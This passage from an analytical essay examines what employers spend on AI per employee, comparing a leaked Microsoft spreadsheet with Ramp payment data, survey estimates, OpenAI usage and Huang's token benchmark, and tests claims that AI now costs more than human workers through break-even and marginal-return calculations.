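The $28,000 entry alone adds $80 to the average for the 350 people. If Customer and Partner Solutions had 50 contributors, the entry would add $560 to that division's average, more than four times its median. The overall median and the division's median would both be the same if the employee had typed $400 instead.

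The yearly figure of $365,000 is also weak because it assumes that the employee spends $28,000 in each of thirteen periods. The $28,000 entry is the highest of about 350, and the highest entry in any month is likely to come from someone whose spending was unusually high that month, perhaps because of a large one-off project. If the same person spent $300 in each of the other twelve periods, the yearly total would be about $31,600, which is 16% of a $200,000 salary rather than 1.8 times that salary.

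Multiplying the median for one period by thirteen doesn't necessarily give the median for the year. Suppose every employee spent $13,000 in one period and nothing in the other twelve, with the expensive periods spread evenly across the year. The median in each period would be zero, even though everyone spent $13,000 over the year. Real spending is less extreme, but if people have busy and quiet months, the median yearly bill could well be higher than $3,900. Averages don't have this problem, because the average yearly bill is the sum of the averages for each period.

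## How Microsoft's figures compare with those of other employers

The median contributor's AI spending of $3,900 a year is small compared with a Microsoft salary, but it is about 20 times what the median business in a large American dataset spends on AI per employee. The median OpenAI researcher uses more than $3,900 of AI in two days.

These comparisons use measurements of what employers spend. Other well-known benchmarks are opinions about what employers should spend, or limits on what their staff may spend. The most famous is the opinion of Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, that an engineer who earns $500,000 should use at least $250,000 worth of tokens a year.

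### What American businesses pay per employee

Ramp began publishing figures for AI spending per employee with *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* in June 2026. The figures are based on card and bill payments by more than 70,000 US businesses, so they measure money paid to suppliers rather than tokens valued at list prices. According to TechInformed, they cover subscriptions to models and coding agents, tokens bought directly, and rented computing for AI.

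Ramp ranks firms by AI spending per employee and reports the median for all firms, for the top 10% and for the top 1%. The median firm in the top 1% spends more on AI per employee than 99.5% of the firms in the ranking.

Each release covers the previous month. The October row below is calculated backwards from the changes reported in the November release, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026).

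| Release in 2026 | Top 1%, per employee per month | Top 10% | Median firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | $7,449 | $611 | $11.38 |
| August | $7,400, later revised to $7,976 | $650 | $11.95 |
| September | $7,205 | not given | not given |
| October | about $9,400 | about $800 | $15.39 |
| November | $10,200 | $801 | $16.32 |

When Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* came out in August, spending in the top group looked flat. A month later, Ramp reported the fall of nearly 10% that drew attention. But Ramp was comparing a revised figure for July with a first estimate for August. It had raised the July figure by about 8% to include late transactions, and August's had not yet arrived. The first estimates for the two months differ by only 2.6%.

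Any decline was brief. The November release implies that spending in September was about 30% above the first estimate for August, although late transactions may explain part of that jump too. The top 1% contains only several hundred firms, so its figure varies more than the others.

*美企前1%大戶月砸萬美元！每名員工AI支出暴增三倍* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the gap between firms as widening rapidly and reports that the top group's spending rose threefold between January and October. The gap is widening in dollars, but the ratio fell slightly between the June and November releases. The median firm's spending grew by 43% and the top group's by 37%, which reduced the top group's spending from about 650 times the median firm's to about 625 times.

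TechInformed calls the median firm the "median adopter", which may mean that Ramp leaves out businesses that pay for no AI. Those businesses were 43% of the total in October, so if they are left out, the median across all Ramp's businesses would be lower than $16.32.

### Company averages and individual use

Comparing the spreadsheet with Ramp's figures requires converting its 28-day amounts to calendar months, which raises the median from $300 to $326 and CoreAI's amount from $975 to $1,059. These amounts might suggest that a typical contributor spends less than half as much as a top-10% firm does per employee, and that CoreAI spends more than such a firm.

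Ramp's figures are hard to compare with the spreadsheet's because Ramp divides a company's whole AI bill by its whole staff, while the spreadsheet lists individuals. If 30 engineers at a 100-person company use $1,000 each per month and the other 70 employees use $10 each, the company spends $307 per employee, but the median employee spends $10.

The Microsoft figure comparable to Ramp's measure would be average AI spending across all 223,000 employees, including those who never use AI. Nobody outside Microsoft knows that average. The spreadsheet's contributors averaged at least $344 per 28 days, or $374 per month. If their true average were three times their median, it would be about $980 per month, and a firm made up only of these contributors would spend more than the top 10% figure of $801.

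Microsoft as a whole would need to spend about $2.1 billion a year on its employees' AI use to reach $801 per employee per month, and $27 billion a year to reach the top 1% figure. A large company with many salespeople, lawyers and administrators would struggle to reach that level, no matter how freely its programmers used agents. Kharazian describes the top 1% as largely venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. Such firms can be small and consist mostly of heavy users.

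Some of the AI these companies buy may not be for their employees. A ten-person start-up that sells a customer-service chatbot might pay $100,000 a month for the tokens the chatbot uses to answer customers. That is $10,000 per employee, almost exactly the top 1% figure, even if the employees write all their code without AI. Kharazian suspects that such chatbots are behind a recent rise in spending by customer support departments. These departments' share of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, compared with 72% for engineering.

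The Microsoft tool shows what each person used, so it should leave out tokens that Microsoft's products use to serve customers. Ramp's top figure is therefore too high for a fair comparison with the spreadsheet. But Ramp's figures may be too low for some firms, because Ramp counts a fairly narrow set of AI suppliers and can't see bills that its customers pay through another service.

### What executives expected to spend

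Surveys can capture costs that card payment data miss. In March 2026, researchers working with the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked executives how much their firms had spent on AI in 2025 and expected to spend in 2026. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of $1,358 per employee for 2025 and an expected $2,068 for 2026. More than half of the firms expected to spend $200 or less.

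The average is so far above the typical answer partly because the researchers weighted firms by employment. Suppose one firm has 10,000 employees and spends $3,000 on each, while nine other firms have ten employees each and spend $100 per employee. The median firm spends $100 per employee, and a simple average of the ten firms is $390. Weighted by employment, the average is $2,974, because almost everyone works for the big firm.

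A few very high answers also raise the average considerably. Barrero and colleagues limited their effect by winsorizing, which means replacing every answer above the 99th percentile with the value at that percentile. This lowered the 2026 average from $3,108 to $2,068, so a third of the unadjusted average came from the amounts by which a handful of firms exceeded the 99th percentile. Winsorizing gives a steadier average, but it understates the total if those answers are accurate. The researchers multiply $2,068 by the number of private-sector employees to get $280 billion for the country. The unadjusted average would give about $420 billion.

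The survey and Ramp's data agree surprisingly well on the typical firm. Ramp's median of $16.32 a month is $196 a year, and more than half of the executives expected to spend no more than $200. The agreement is partly coincidence, because the executives were forecasting in March and were also asked to count hardware, training and support from IT staff.

The highest-spending tenth of firms in the survey expected to spend at least $2,800 per employee in 2026, while Ramp's top tenth were spending at a yearly rate of about $9,600 per employee in October. These figures aren't directly comparable, because $2,800 is the minimum for the survey's top tenth and $9,600 is the middle of Ramp's. Ramp's data also covers only firms that chose its cards and payment services, which may not resemble American firms in general, and AI spending grew after the survey.

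In the survey, firms in professional and business services expected to spend $3,470 per employee in 2026, while manufacturers expected to spend nearly $900. The Microsoft contributors' average is a better match for these figures than their median. That average is at least $4,500 a year, more than twice the survey's overall average, even though the executives' figures include equipment and training that the Microsoft tool doesn't count.

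### OpenAI's researchers

Staff at AI companies use far more AI. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* put the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day at list prices. This figure is for individual use, like those in the spreadsheet, so it is easier to compare with them than a company average would be.

The highest entry at Microsoft is $1,000 per calendar day, or $1,400 per working day. An earlier post in the same series, from September, doesn't specify which kind of day OpenAI uses for its dollar amounts, although it measures agents' running time against an eight-hour workday. The median researcher's figure is 1.7 times the Microsoft maximum if OpenAI means working days and 2.4 times if it means calendar days.

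Neither conversion quite fits how businesses use AI. Kharazian (2026) found in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that Sunday accounted for 6.3% of weekly token use in the third quarter of 2026, less than half of an even one-seventh share. If Saturday was similar, an employee with the same pattern who spent $28,000 in 28 days would have spent about $1,220 on each weekday. An employee with the same total whose agents ran all weekend would have spent closer to $1,000.

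The dates affect the comparison more than whether the figures are per working day or per calendar day. In mid-August, while Microsoft employees were filling in their spreadsheet or just after, OpenAI's median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day. That was below the Microsoft maximum but about 40 times the Microsoft median of $15 per working day. A tenth of OpenAI's researchers were already using more than $7,000 a day, so an amount that made headlines at Microsoft would have been unremarkable at OpenAI.

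The increase from $600 to $2,400 a day is two doublings, about the pace Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. Because use is changing so quickly, a yearly figure for OpenAI is only a projection of the daily rate. At $2,400 on each of 260 working days, the median researcher would use $624,000 worth of AI a year, but nobody at the median has kept that up for a year, and use may keep rising. At the top end, Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports use of up to $23,000 a day, which would exceed the highest Microsoft entry by the second day.

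These researchers run many agents at once. By mid-August, the research organisation's agents ran for a combined 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or about 25 hours, for each workday of human labour. At the Claude Opus 5.5 prices used earlier, an agent running nonstop costs about $6,000 over 28 days, so $2,400 a day would pay for 11 such agents.

In the September post, "researcher" means everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the high median isn't the result of counting only a few star scientists. But it leaves out the rest of the company, where agent use was growing more slowly.

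OpenAI also has unusual reasons to let its staff use so much AI. It doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and its researchers work to improve them. A bank or retailer that matched the $2,400 would pay OpenAI's list prices for work that probably gains less from the models.

### Huang's $250,000 of tokens

Huang proposed his benchmark on a podcast in March 2026, during Nvidia's annual conference. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he'd be "deeply alarmed"* quotes him calling it a "thought experiment". Huang said he would be furious if an engineer earning $500,000 had used only $5,000 worth of tokens by the end of the year, and alarmed by anything under $250,000. He compared such an engineer to a chip designer who insists on using paper and pencil instead of design software.

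Huang also said he could imagine giving every Nvidia engineer tokens worth about half of their base pay, on top of that pay, so that they could be "amplified 10 times" (quoted in Angelo, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang thinks $1 trillion won't be enough*). He was talking about the future, although the article's headline presents it as current practice.

Nvidia earns more when companies use more tokens, because it sells the chips that produce them. Its revenue in fiscal 2026 was $215.9 billion, and at the same conference Huang forecast at least $1 trillion of demand through 2027. Nvidia's financial interest is a good reason to want evidence beyond his word. He could still be right, because an engineer whose output rose tenfold would be well worth another $250,000.

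The comparison with design software supports giving engineers the tool, but it doesn't justify any particular level of spending on it. A target in dollars also gets harder to meet when prices fall. The price that Ramp's customers paid fell 41% between March and September, so an engineer who used the same number of tokens in both months could have met the target in March and fallen well short of it in September.

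Most Microsoft contributors spent little enough on AI to alarm Huang. The median of $3,900 a year is below even the $5,000 in his example, although Microsoft's salaries are also lower than the $500,000 he used. But at least two contributors spent at a yearly rate above half of their base salary, if they earned no more than the published maximum. One is the employee with the $28,000 entry. The other works in Security and had a $10,000 entry, which at a yearly rate equals 56% of the highest salary in that division.

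In June, Ramp responded to what it called high-profile proclamations that companies should spend as much on AI as on a software engineer's salary. It wrote that "no one is actually doing that", then softened this to very few firms, if any. It added that even the top 1% of firms spent less on AI per employee each month than half of a typical engineer's monthly salary. For $7,449 a month to be less than half, the typical salary must be more than about $179,000 a year. For October's $10,200, the salary must be more than about $245,000, so Ramp's statement may already be out of date.

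In September, Roytburg compared the top 1%'s spending with Huang's target and found that it was about a third of that amount. By October, their spending had reached 49% of the target, which is $250,000 a year, or $20,833 a month.

Both comparisons probably understate spending per engineer, because they divide by everyone on the payroll. If engineering's 72% share of AI spending applies to the top 1% of firms, they spend about $7,340 a month on AI for engineering, averaged across all employees. That is $20,980 per engineer if engineers are 35% of the staff, which is slightly more than Huang's target, or $14,700 if they are half.

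The firms in the top group may well have that many engineers, but part of their AI spending probably goes to running products rather than helping staff. Ramp's published figures don't separate the two, so they don't show whether anyone has reached Huang's benchmark. They do show that spending at that level is far from normal, since the middle firm in the top 10% spends less than 4% of the benchmark per employee.

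### Uber's limit as a share of pay

Uber limits each employee to $1,500 a month on any one AI coding tool. Willison assumed that an engineer actively uses two such tools, which gives a limit of $36,000 a year. He compared this with the median pay package for Uber's US software engineers, which is $330,000 on Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay data. The limit is about 11% of that package.

The percentage depends on how many tools an engineer uses. It would be 5.5% with one tool and 16% with three. It is also a maximum, so the typical engineer must spend less unless nearly everyone reaches the limit. Willison's own use, about $1,000 a month with each of two providers, would put him a third below the limit.

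Uber's $1,500 limit is weak evidence of what the tools are worth to the company, though Willison thinks it gives some indication. Uber presumably doubts that spending more than that is worthwhile for most employees, but the first few hundred dollars could be worth many times their cost. Uber may also have chosen a round number that would restrict only its most extravagant users.

A $36,000 limit would hardly affect most of Microsoft's contributors. Their median spending is about a ninth of that amount, and even CoreAI's median is about a third. The $28,000 entry, however, is roughly ten times what an Uber engineer with two tools could spend in the same period.

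### The benchmarks on a yearly basis

All amounts in the table are yearly rates, with those for Ramp and OpenAI based on the latest available month. The company averages include employees who use no AI, so the table doesn't rank employers by how much their AI users spend.

| Benchmark | Kind of figure | AI spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| Median firm, Ramp | Company average | $196 |
| US firms, Barrero and colleagues | Average expected for 2026, with hardware, training and IT staff | $2,068 |
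| Microsoft, median contributor | Individual use | $3,900 |
| Top 10% of firms, Ramp | Company average | $9,600 |
| Microsoft, median in CoreAI | Individual use | $12,700 |
| Uber, two tools, Willison | Limit per engineer | $36,000 |
| Top 1% of firms, Ramp | Company average, possibly with tokens for products | $122,000 |
| Huang, for a $500,000 engineer | Recommended minimum | $250,000 |
| Microsoft, highest entry | Individual use | $365,000 |
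| OpenAI, median researcher | Individual use at list prices | $624,000 for working days, $876,000 for calendar days |

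## The claim that AI now costs more than people

In May 2026, three months before the spreadsheet leaked, Fortune published an article about Microsoft with a headline calling AI "more expensive than paying human employees". Its writer, Angelo, reports that Microsoft was cancelling most of its direct licences for Claude Code and that Uber had used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. The article gives no figure for what Microsoft spent on AI or what people would have charged for the same work. Its only comparison of AI costs with pay is a quotation from an Nvidia executive.

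The cancelled Claude Code licences are weak evidence that AI costs more than people. Microsoft replaced one AI tool with another, moving the engineers to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent from its own subsidiary. If it had found AI more expensive than people, it would probably have hired people instead. At most, the switch suggests that Claude Code cost too much compared with Copilot CLI.

The claim became stronger as it was retold. Windows Central's *Microsoft’s own data suggests AI is more expensive than hiring humans* (2026) cites Fortune, but neither article contains any such data. Windows Central also repeats a consultant's story about an unnamed client that spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it had set no limits. That sum would cover one month of 20,000 employees at a loaded cost of $300,000 a year each. The story doesn't include the client's headcount, so the sum can't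 be compared with its payroll.

### What the executives said

Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning, as saying that, for his team, the cost of compute is "far beyond the costs of the employees". Compute means computing power, which a research team may need to train new models as well as to use existing ones.

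Catanzaro's researchers both build AI models and use AI. Goldman (2026), in *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs*, reports that he has led the team building Nemotron, a family of AI models that anyone can download, and that his staff also use AI heavily in their own work. Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro* describes him as one of three vice presidents leading more than 500 technical staff on Nemotron. Tom's Hardware mentions the team's work on Nvidia's models when it discusses his remark, but Angelo, Axios and Rogelberg (2026), in *‘The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employee’*, do not.

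For a team that trains models, the remark is unsurprising. Goldman puts the price of one of Nvidia's AI chips at over $30,000, so ten chips cost at least as much as a year of an employee whose loaded cost is $300,000. If Nvidia spread the cost of the chips over four years, it would need 40 chips per researcher to match that annual cost. This spending wouldn't mean that the chips were replacing researchers, just as an observatory may spend more on its telescope than on its astronomers without replacing them.

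PC Gamer's *Nvidia's VP of deep learning says AI workers are already 'far beyond'* notes that Catanzaro didn't say whether he meant the total cost or the cost per worker. This hardly matters compared with what the compute was used for. If a team's compute costs more than its employees in total, it also costs more per employee, because both totals are divided by the same number of people.

Brendan Foody, the head of Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, made a claim closer to the headline in a June 2026 episode of the podcast 20VC, *Mercor CEO on Why Application Layer Companies Have No Defensibility*. Podcast Digest's notes on the episode quote him as saying that Mercor spends more on tokens for its internal agents than on "employee headcount". He also bet that the average large company would spend more on compute than on staff within five years.

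Foody was talking about using models rather than training them, but "employee headcount" probably leaves out most of the people whose work Mercor pays for. According to the same notes, the company pays out more than $3 million a day, or about $1.1 billion a year, through a network of five million people. If the recipients are contractors, none of that counts as spending on employees. Foody also disputes that AI will displace labour, so he evidently doesn't think Mercor's token bill shows that agents are replacing its staff.

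The individual cases are even weaker evidence. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) cites Max Linder, a software engineer in Stockholm, who told the New York Times that he probably spends more than his salary on Claude. He may well be right, but this is one person's guess about his own bill.

### The argument and its premises

To get from these statements to the conclusion that AI is the dearer way to get work done, one needs three premises:

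1. A company spends more on AI per employee than it pays that employee.
2. The AI does work that the employee would otherwise do.
3. The AI's work is worth the same as the employee's.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. But Catanzaro and Foody spoke only about the size of two budgets, which is relevant to just the first premise.

The claim is false for the typical Microsoft contributor, whose AI spending is at most a few percent of base salary. TNW's *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* reports that individual engineers at the company spent $500 to $2,000 a month on Claude Code tokens. The top of that range, $24,000 a year, is 22% of the lowest base salary in the spreadsheet. The claim is true for the employee with the $28,000 entry if that spending continued all year, and perhaps for a few others with five-figure entries.

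The claim comes closer to being true at OpenAI. The $600 a day that OpenAI reported for its median researcher's AI use in mid-August amounts to about $156,000 over 260 working days. That is roughly half of a $300,000 loaded cost per employee, and OpenAI's researchers probably cost more, so the claim was still false for the median researcher then. Researchers' AI use has risen steeply since, and the claim may now be true for many of them. Fortune (2026) describes the $600 as computing costs, but it is based on list prices, and OpenAI's own cost may be much lower.

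Hale (2026), in *'Token discipline will not emerge through developer choice alone'*, reports a forecast that AI coding costs will overtake developers' salaries by 2028. CoreAI's median of $12,700 a year would have to grow almost ninefold to reach even the lowest salary in the spreadsheet, nearly tripling in each of the next two years. The median for all contributors would have to grow 28-fold. The forecast isn't absurd for teams that already use agents heavily, given how fast spending has risen at OpenAI, but it looks far-fetched for the typical Microsoft contributor.

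### Substitutes and complements

Even where AI costs more than the employee, it may not be doing the employee's job. A substitute for labour does work in place of a person, so the company can produce the same amount with fewer people or fewer hours. A complement makes a person's work more productive. In a call centre, software that settles a complaint on its own is a substitute, while software that finds the customer's records and drafts a reply for an employee to send is a complement. Economists distinguish the two by whether a company wants less labour or more when the technology gets cheaper. It wants less if the technology is a substitute and more if it is a complement.

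The cost of a tool can be compared directly with a worker's pay if the tool replaces the worker, but if the worker uses the tool, its cost comes on top of pay. A lorry may cost more to buy and run than its driver earns, but a haulage company wouldn't save money by selling it, because the driver can't move the goods without it.

The same software can complement some workers and replace others. Software that drafts replies may let ten call-centre employees handle the calls that used to take twelve, complementing the ten and replacing the other two. *Our AI agent experience* (Cohen, 2026) describes a business that used AI agents, dropped several marketing jobs paying $60,000 each and hired one person at a far higher salary. If it dropped three jobs and paid the new employee $130,000, it would save $50,000 a year in salaries. Assuming the marketing was as good as before, the agents would lower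 its costs only if they cost less than $50,000 a year.

Everyone in the Microsoft spreadsheet was still an employee, so AI had not replaced them and is naturally described as a complement to their work. AI could still substitute for workers elsewhere, since a team whose agents write more of its code may hire fewer people. Rogelberg notes that Microsoft had offered thousands of employees a voluntary buyout, the largest in its history. But a company may also cut staff to pay for data centres or because it had hired too many people, so the buyout doesn't show that AI took over the work.

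Microsoft's clearest claim about substituting AI for people is that it saved money. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Touts $500 Million AI Savings While Slashing Jobs* (2025), the company's chief commercial officer told employees that AI had saved more than $500 million in its call centres the previous year. The account comes from one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether the figure is net of the AI's cost. Still, the reported saving fits poorly with a headline that presents Microsoft as proof that AI costs more than people.

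Rogelberg cites a 2024 MIT study in support of Catanzaro. The study found that automation was economically viable in 23% of roles where vision is a primary part of the work, and that people were cheaper in the other 77%. The researchers compared the cost of AI with that of the labour it would replace, so the study is more relevant to the headline than a team's compute bill. But they studied visual work, and the result is too old and too narrow to support a claim about coding agents in 2026.

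The claim also assumes that the AI's work and the employee's are worth the same. Swan AI, a start-up, shows why this assumption matters. Ashford's *What Happens When AI Costs More Than Workers?* puts its AI bill at $113,000 for one month, for a team of four. That is $28,250 per person, almost the same as Microsoft's highest entry. Swan's head, Amos Bar-Joseph, boasted about the bill, saying that the company grows with "intelligence, not headcount".

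If Swan's agents replace labour, the fair comparison is with the people Swan would otherwise have hired, regardless of the size of its present team. At a loaded cost of $25,000 a month each, $113,000 would pay for about four and a half employees. If the agents do the work of ten employees, Swan pays less than half what those employees would cost, but if they do the work of two, it pays more than double.

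### The break-even gain

A complement pays for itself when the extra output it brings is worth more than it costs. Suppose an employee's loaded cost is *w* a year and the employee's output is worth at least that much to the company. If AI raises this output by a fraction *g*, and the extra output is as valuable as the rest, the company gains at least *g* × *w*. AI spending of *s* a year therefore pays when

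*g* > *s* / *w*

The break-even gain in output is *s*/*w*. AI that costs more than the employee can still break even, but only if it more than doubles the employee's output.

The table below assumes a loaded cost of $300,000. The last column converts the gain into the working time the employee used to need to produce the extra output now required each week.

| Microsoft figure | AI spending over 28 days | Break-even gain | Extra output per 40-hour week |
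|---|---|---|---|
| Median, Customer and Partner Solutions | $134 | 0.6% | 14 minutes' worth |
| Median, all contributors | $300 | 1.3% | 31 minutes' worth |
| Median, CoreAI | $975 | 4.2% | 1 hour 42 minutes' worth |
| Highest entry, Security | $10,000 | 43% | 17 hours' worth |
| Highest entry, all contributors | $28,000 | 122% | 49 hours' worth |

An employee with the median bill needs to gain only about half an hour of work a week to cover it. The employee with the $28,000 bill would have to work at more than twice their former pace all week, finishing in 18 hours what used to take 40. That may be possible for someone who directs many agents at once, but it would be a large gain from any tool.

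These percentages depend on the employee's cost and the price of the AI. A junior employee with a loaded cost of $150,000 would need a gain of 2.6%, or about an hour a week, to cover the median bill. If the AI costs Microsoft only half the amount its tool shows, every required gain in the table halves.

An employee who saves half an hour with AI may not produce more, because the time may go to a longer lunch or unproductive meetings. The Next Web has reported that most of the hours AI saves are wasted. If only a quarter of the saved time becomes useful work, the median contributor has to save about two hours a week to cover the AI spending, and the median contributor in CoreAI nearly seven.

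The extra output may also be worth less than ordinary output. A sensible team does its most valuable work first, so the extra projects AI makes possible are probably ones it would otherwise have put off. Faster programming may add nothing if finished code has to wait a week for review. If extra output is worth half as much as ordinary output, the required gain doubles. When the wasted time is also counted, the median contributor must then save about four hours a week to justify the spending, and the one in CoreAI almost 14.

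The error could also go the other way, because pay is a poor measure of what someone's work is worth, especially at a company whose products have hundreds of millions of users. If an engineer costs $300,000 but produces $1.5 million of value, a gain of 0.26%, or about six minutes a week, covers the median bill. This is why the calculation assumes only that output is worth *at least* the loaded cost. An employee whose work is worth less than that would lose the company money even without any AI spending.

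A company can also pass the test and waste money. Suppose an engineer with a loaded cost of $300,000 spends $40,000 a year on AI and produces 20% more, worth $60,000. The gain exceeds the cost of the AI. But if $10,000 of AI would have raised output by 18%, worth $54,000, the other $30,000 bought only $6,000 of extra output. To set a sensible budget, a manager needs to know how much output the last few thousand dollars add, which an average gain doesn't show.

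### The cost of a finished task

When AI does a job instead of a person, the company should compare what each costs for a result it can use. For AI, this includes the time people spend checking its work, and the attempts that fail:

cost per finished task = (AI cost per attempt + checking cost per attempt) / share of attempts that succeed

The 50-step coding session priced earlier costs $1.49 on Claude Opus 5.5. If an engineer who costs $150 an hour spends 20 minutes checking the result, each attempt costs $51.49. If half the attempts succeed, a finished task costs $103, of which only $3 is for AI. An engineer who could do the task alone in an hour would cost $150, so the agent is cheaper. If only a third of the attempts succeeded, a finished task would cost $154, slightly more than the engineer working alone.

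Halving the price of tokens would save about $1.50 per task in the first case, while raising the success rate from a half to two-thirds would save $26. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) similarly argues that the price per token is almost useless for judging the cost of a task, because repeated steps and failures matter far more. The machine's share of the cost can be much larger, though, for tasks that take an agent thousands of steps or need expensive experiments.

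METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured such a case using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible (METR, 2026). From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated that a person needs about 16 hours to make the training 1% faster. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

METR then had AI agents attempt to improve on a record from March 2026. Experiments on specialised chips made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR tested the programs again, so they did not finish the task at any level of spending. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but METR judged that the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of their contributions.

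METR compared the agents with people by finding the budget at which both achieve the same improvement, which it calls the expenditure horizon. Below that budget, an agent achieves more than a person for the same money, and above it, less. The agents' horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. A person with $3,000 would be expected to make the training 1.2% faster. The best agent did about as well at that budget and worse than a person at larger ones.

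An agent tends to find the easy improvements quickly and then get stuck. Suppose it makes training 0.8% faster for the first $500 and another 0.4% faster for the next $2,500. The full 1.2% then costs $3,000, the same as it would with a person. If a person could make the last 0.4% improvement for $1,000, using the agent first and then the person would cost $1,500, half as much as using either alone. This assumes that the agent hasn't taken the improvements that the person would have found most easily.

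AI is therefore cheaper than people for part of this job and more expensive for the rest, a difference that can't be seen in a single ratio of AI spending to pay. The exact amounts are less certain, because the human estimate relies mainly on two people's recollections, METR thinks its agents ran more experiments than they needed to, and companies have since released stronger models. Better agents would presumably stay ahead of people up to a larger budget, and METR expects that at some point people won't catch up at any budget.

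### Shared bills and reversible spending

Microsoft's tool counts AI use against individual employees, but a large bill may pay for work that many people use. The employee with the $28,000 entry might, for example, have set up agents that prepare customer account summaries for 50 colleagues. The yearly bill of $365,000 would then come to $7,300 per colleague, and each would have to gain 2.4%, rather than one person gaining 122%. Nothing published about the entry shows whether this happened.

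AI spending is also easier to reverse than hiring. Cohen argues that a company can recover from overspending in the next quarter but not from falling behind. The second claim is doubtful, since a company that waits can buy better models later at lower prices, but the first is more convincing. A company that spends on AI at a rate of $100,000 a year and stops after three months has lost $25,000. Hiring someone at the same yearly cost and ending the job after three months might also have meant paying for recruitment and severance, and the employee would have lost a job. Microsoft evidently considers its engineers' AI spending adjustable, since it limited the amount while still wanting, as 404 Media reports, to be an "AI-first" company.

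This flexibility can justify paying somewhat more for AI than for the same work by people. But it shrinks once a company depends on its agents. A business that has laid off its staff can't cut its AI bill without losing output, and it is exposed to price increases. Rogelberg cites an estimate from Tropic, a firm that manages companies' spending, that AI software fees rose by 20% to 37% in a year, even as many models' token prices fell. Keith Lee, an AI and finance professor whom Rogelberg interviewed, says AI must become more predictable as well as cheaper before it can replace labour on a large scale.

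### Where AI is a costly input

The headline is partly true, because AI has become expensive enough to compete with hiring, at least in teams that use agents heavily. At CoreAI's median, AI for ten people costs $127,000 a year, which is more than the lowest base salary in the spreadsheet and far more than ordinary office software for the same ten people.

At a loaded cost of $300,000 per engineer, AI for 24 such people costs about as much as employing a 25th. A manager with a fixed budget might have to choose between the AI and the new engineer. The engineer would add roughly 4% to the team's output, perhaps less after the time colleagues spend on training and coordination. The AI is the better purchase if it adds more than that. A team at Microsoft's overall median would need about 77 people before its AI cost as much as one more engineer.

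## Whether heavier spending brings more output

The average return on AI spending is the value of the extra output AI brings divided by total spending. The marginal return is the value the next dollar brings. The $40,000 spent on AI for the engineer described earlier returned an average of $1.50 per dollar, but the last $30,000 returned only 20 cents per dollar.

The average can also make good spending look bad. Suppose an engineer's first $1,000 of AI brings $20,000 of output and the next $1,000 brings $3,000. The average return falls from $20 per dollar to $11.50, even though the second $1,000 brings three times its cost. A manager deciding whether to let someone spend more can't change what the earlier dollars bought, so only the return on the additional spending matters.

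Companies mostly see averages for AI spending and output. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes a GitHub dashboard that relates Copilot use to cost per developer, share of payroll and pull requests per month. None of these measures shows how much output the last few hundred dollars of spending added.

The marginal cost is easier to measure when a task has a checkable answer. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared agents with chatbots at writing programs for economic statistics. Agent runs cost 3.4 times as much as chatbot runs, and each additional correct answer cost between 2 cents and $1.13, depending on the model. But agents removed only about half of the cases where a program ran normally but returned a wrong value, so someone still had to check the work.

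### Jellyfish's data

Most engineering work can't be checked against a set of correct answers, so studies usually measure output by counting pull requests. Jellyfish's *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026) covers 12,000 developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026. At Anthropic's list prices, the median developer used about $52 worth of tokens a month, the developer at the 75th percentile $227 and the one at the 90th percentile $691. Microsoft's median contributor, at about $326 a month, would fall between the 75th and 90th percentiles.

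Jellyfish could match token use with merged pull requests for about 7,500 of these developers. Those who used the fewest tokens merged 0.77 pull requests a week, and those who used the most merged 2.15. The median developer used about 7 million tokens per pull request, and the top tenth used about 69 million. Jellyfish summed up the results as nearly ten times the tokens for about twice the output, but the tenfold figure is per pull request, so a developer with twice the output would use about twenty times as many tokens in total.

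The lowest-spending fifth of developers used $3 of AI in the quarter and merged 11 pull requests on average, while the highest-spending fifth used $1,822 and merged 23. Jellyfish puts the cost per pull request at 28 cents for the lowest group and $89 for the highest. The highest group merged 12 more pull requests for an extra $1,819, or about $152 for each additional one. That is well above the $89 average because the heavy users would presumably have merged many of their 23 with hardly any AI.

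In a later half-year report, Jellyfish sorts 324 companies by tokens per user. The first 0.7 million tokens are associated with about eight pull requests, or almost 11 per million. Each later step up in usage adds well under one per million, and one step is negative. But the first 0.7 million tokens can hardly have produced eight pull requests, since the single repair that Sepidband and colleagues traced took 2.7 million. Unless Jellyfish leaves out cache reads, the initial jump probably reflects differences between the companies, such as how much their staff program.

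The same report concludes that heavy spending pays for itself once a pull request brings in more than about $69. That threshold is very low for a professional team. An engineer who costs $16,000 a month and merges 2.15 pull requests a week costs more than $1,700 in pay per pull request, so a company that earned only $69 from each would lose money on the engineer with or without AI.

Jellyfish sells software for measuring engineers' work and managing token costs, so it benefits when companies worry about how efficiently they use tokens. Its summary makes its numbers sound more worrying than they are.

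### Ten times the cost for twice the output

Conaway (2026), writing for DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, argues in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* that teams with the highest token budgets often get only slightly more output for ten times the cost. Conaway treats this as a sign of poor returns, but that conclusion leaves out the engineer's pay, which is the largest cost.

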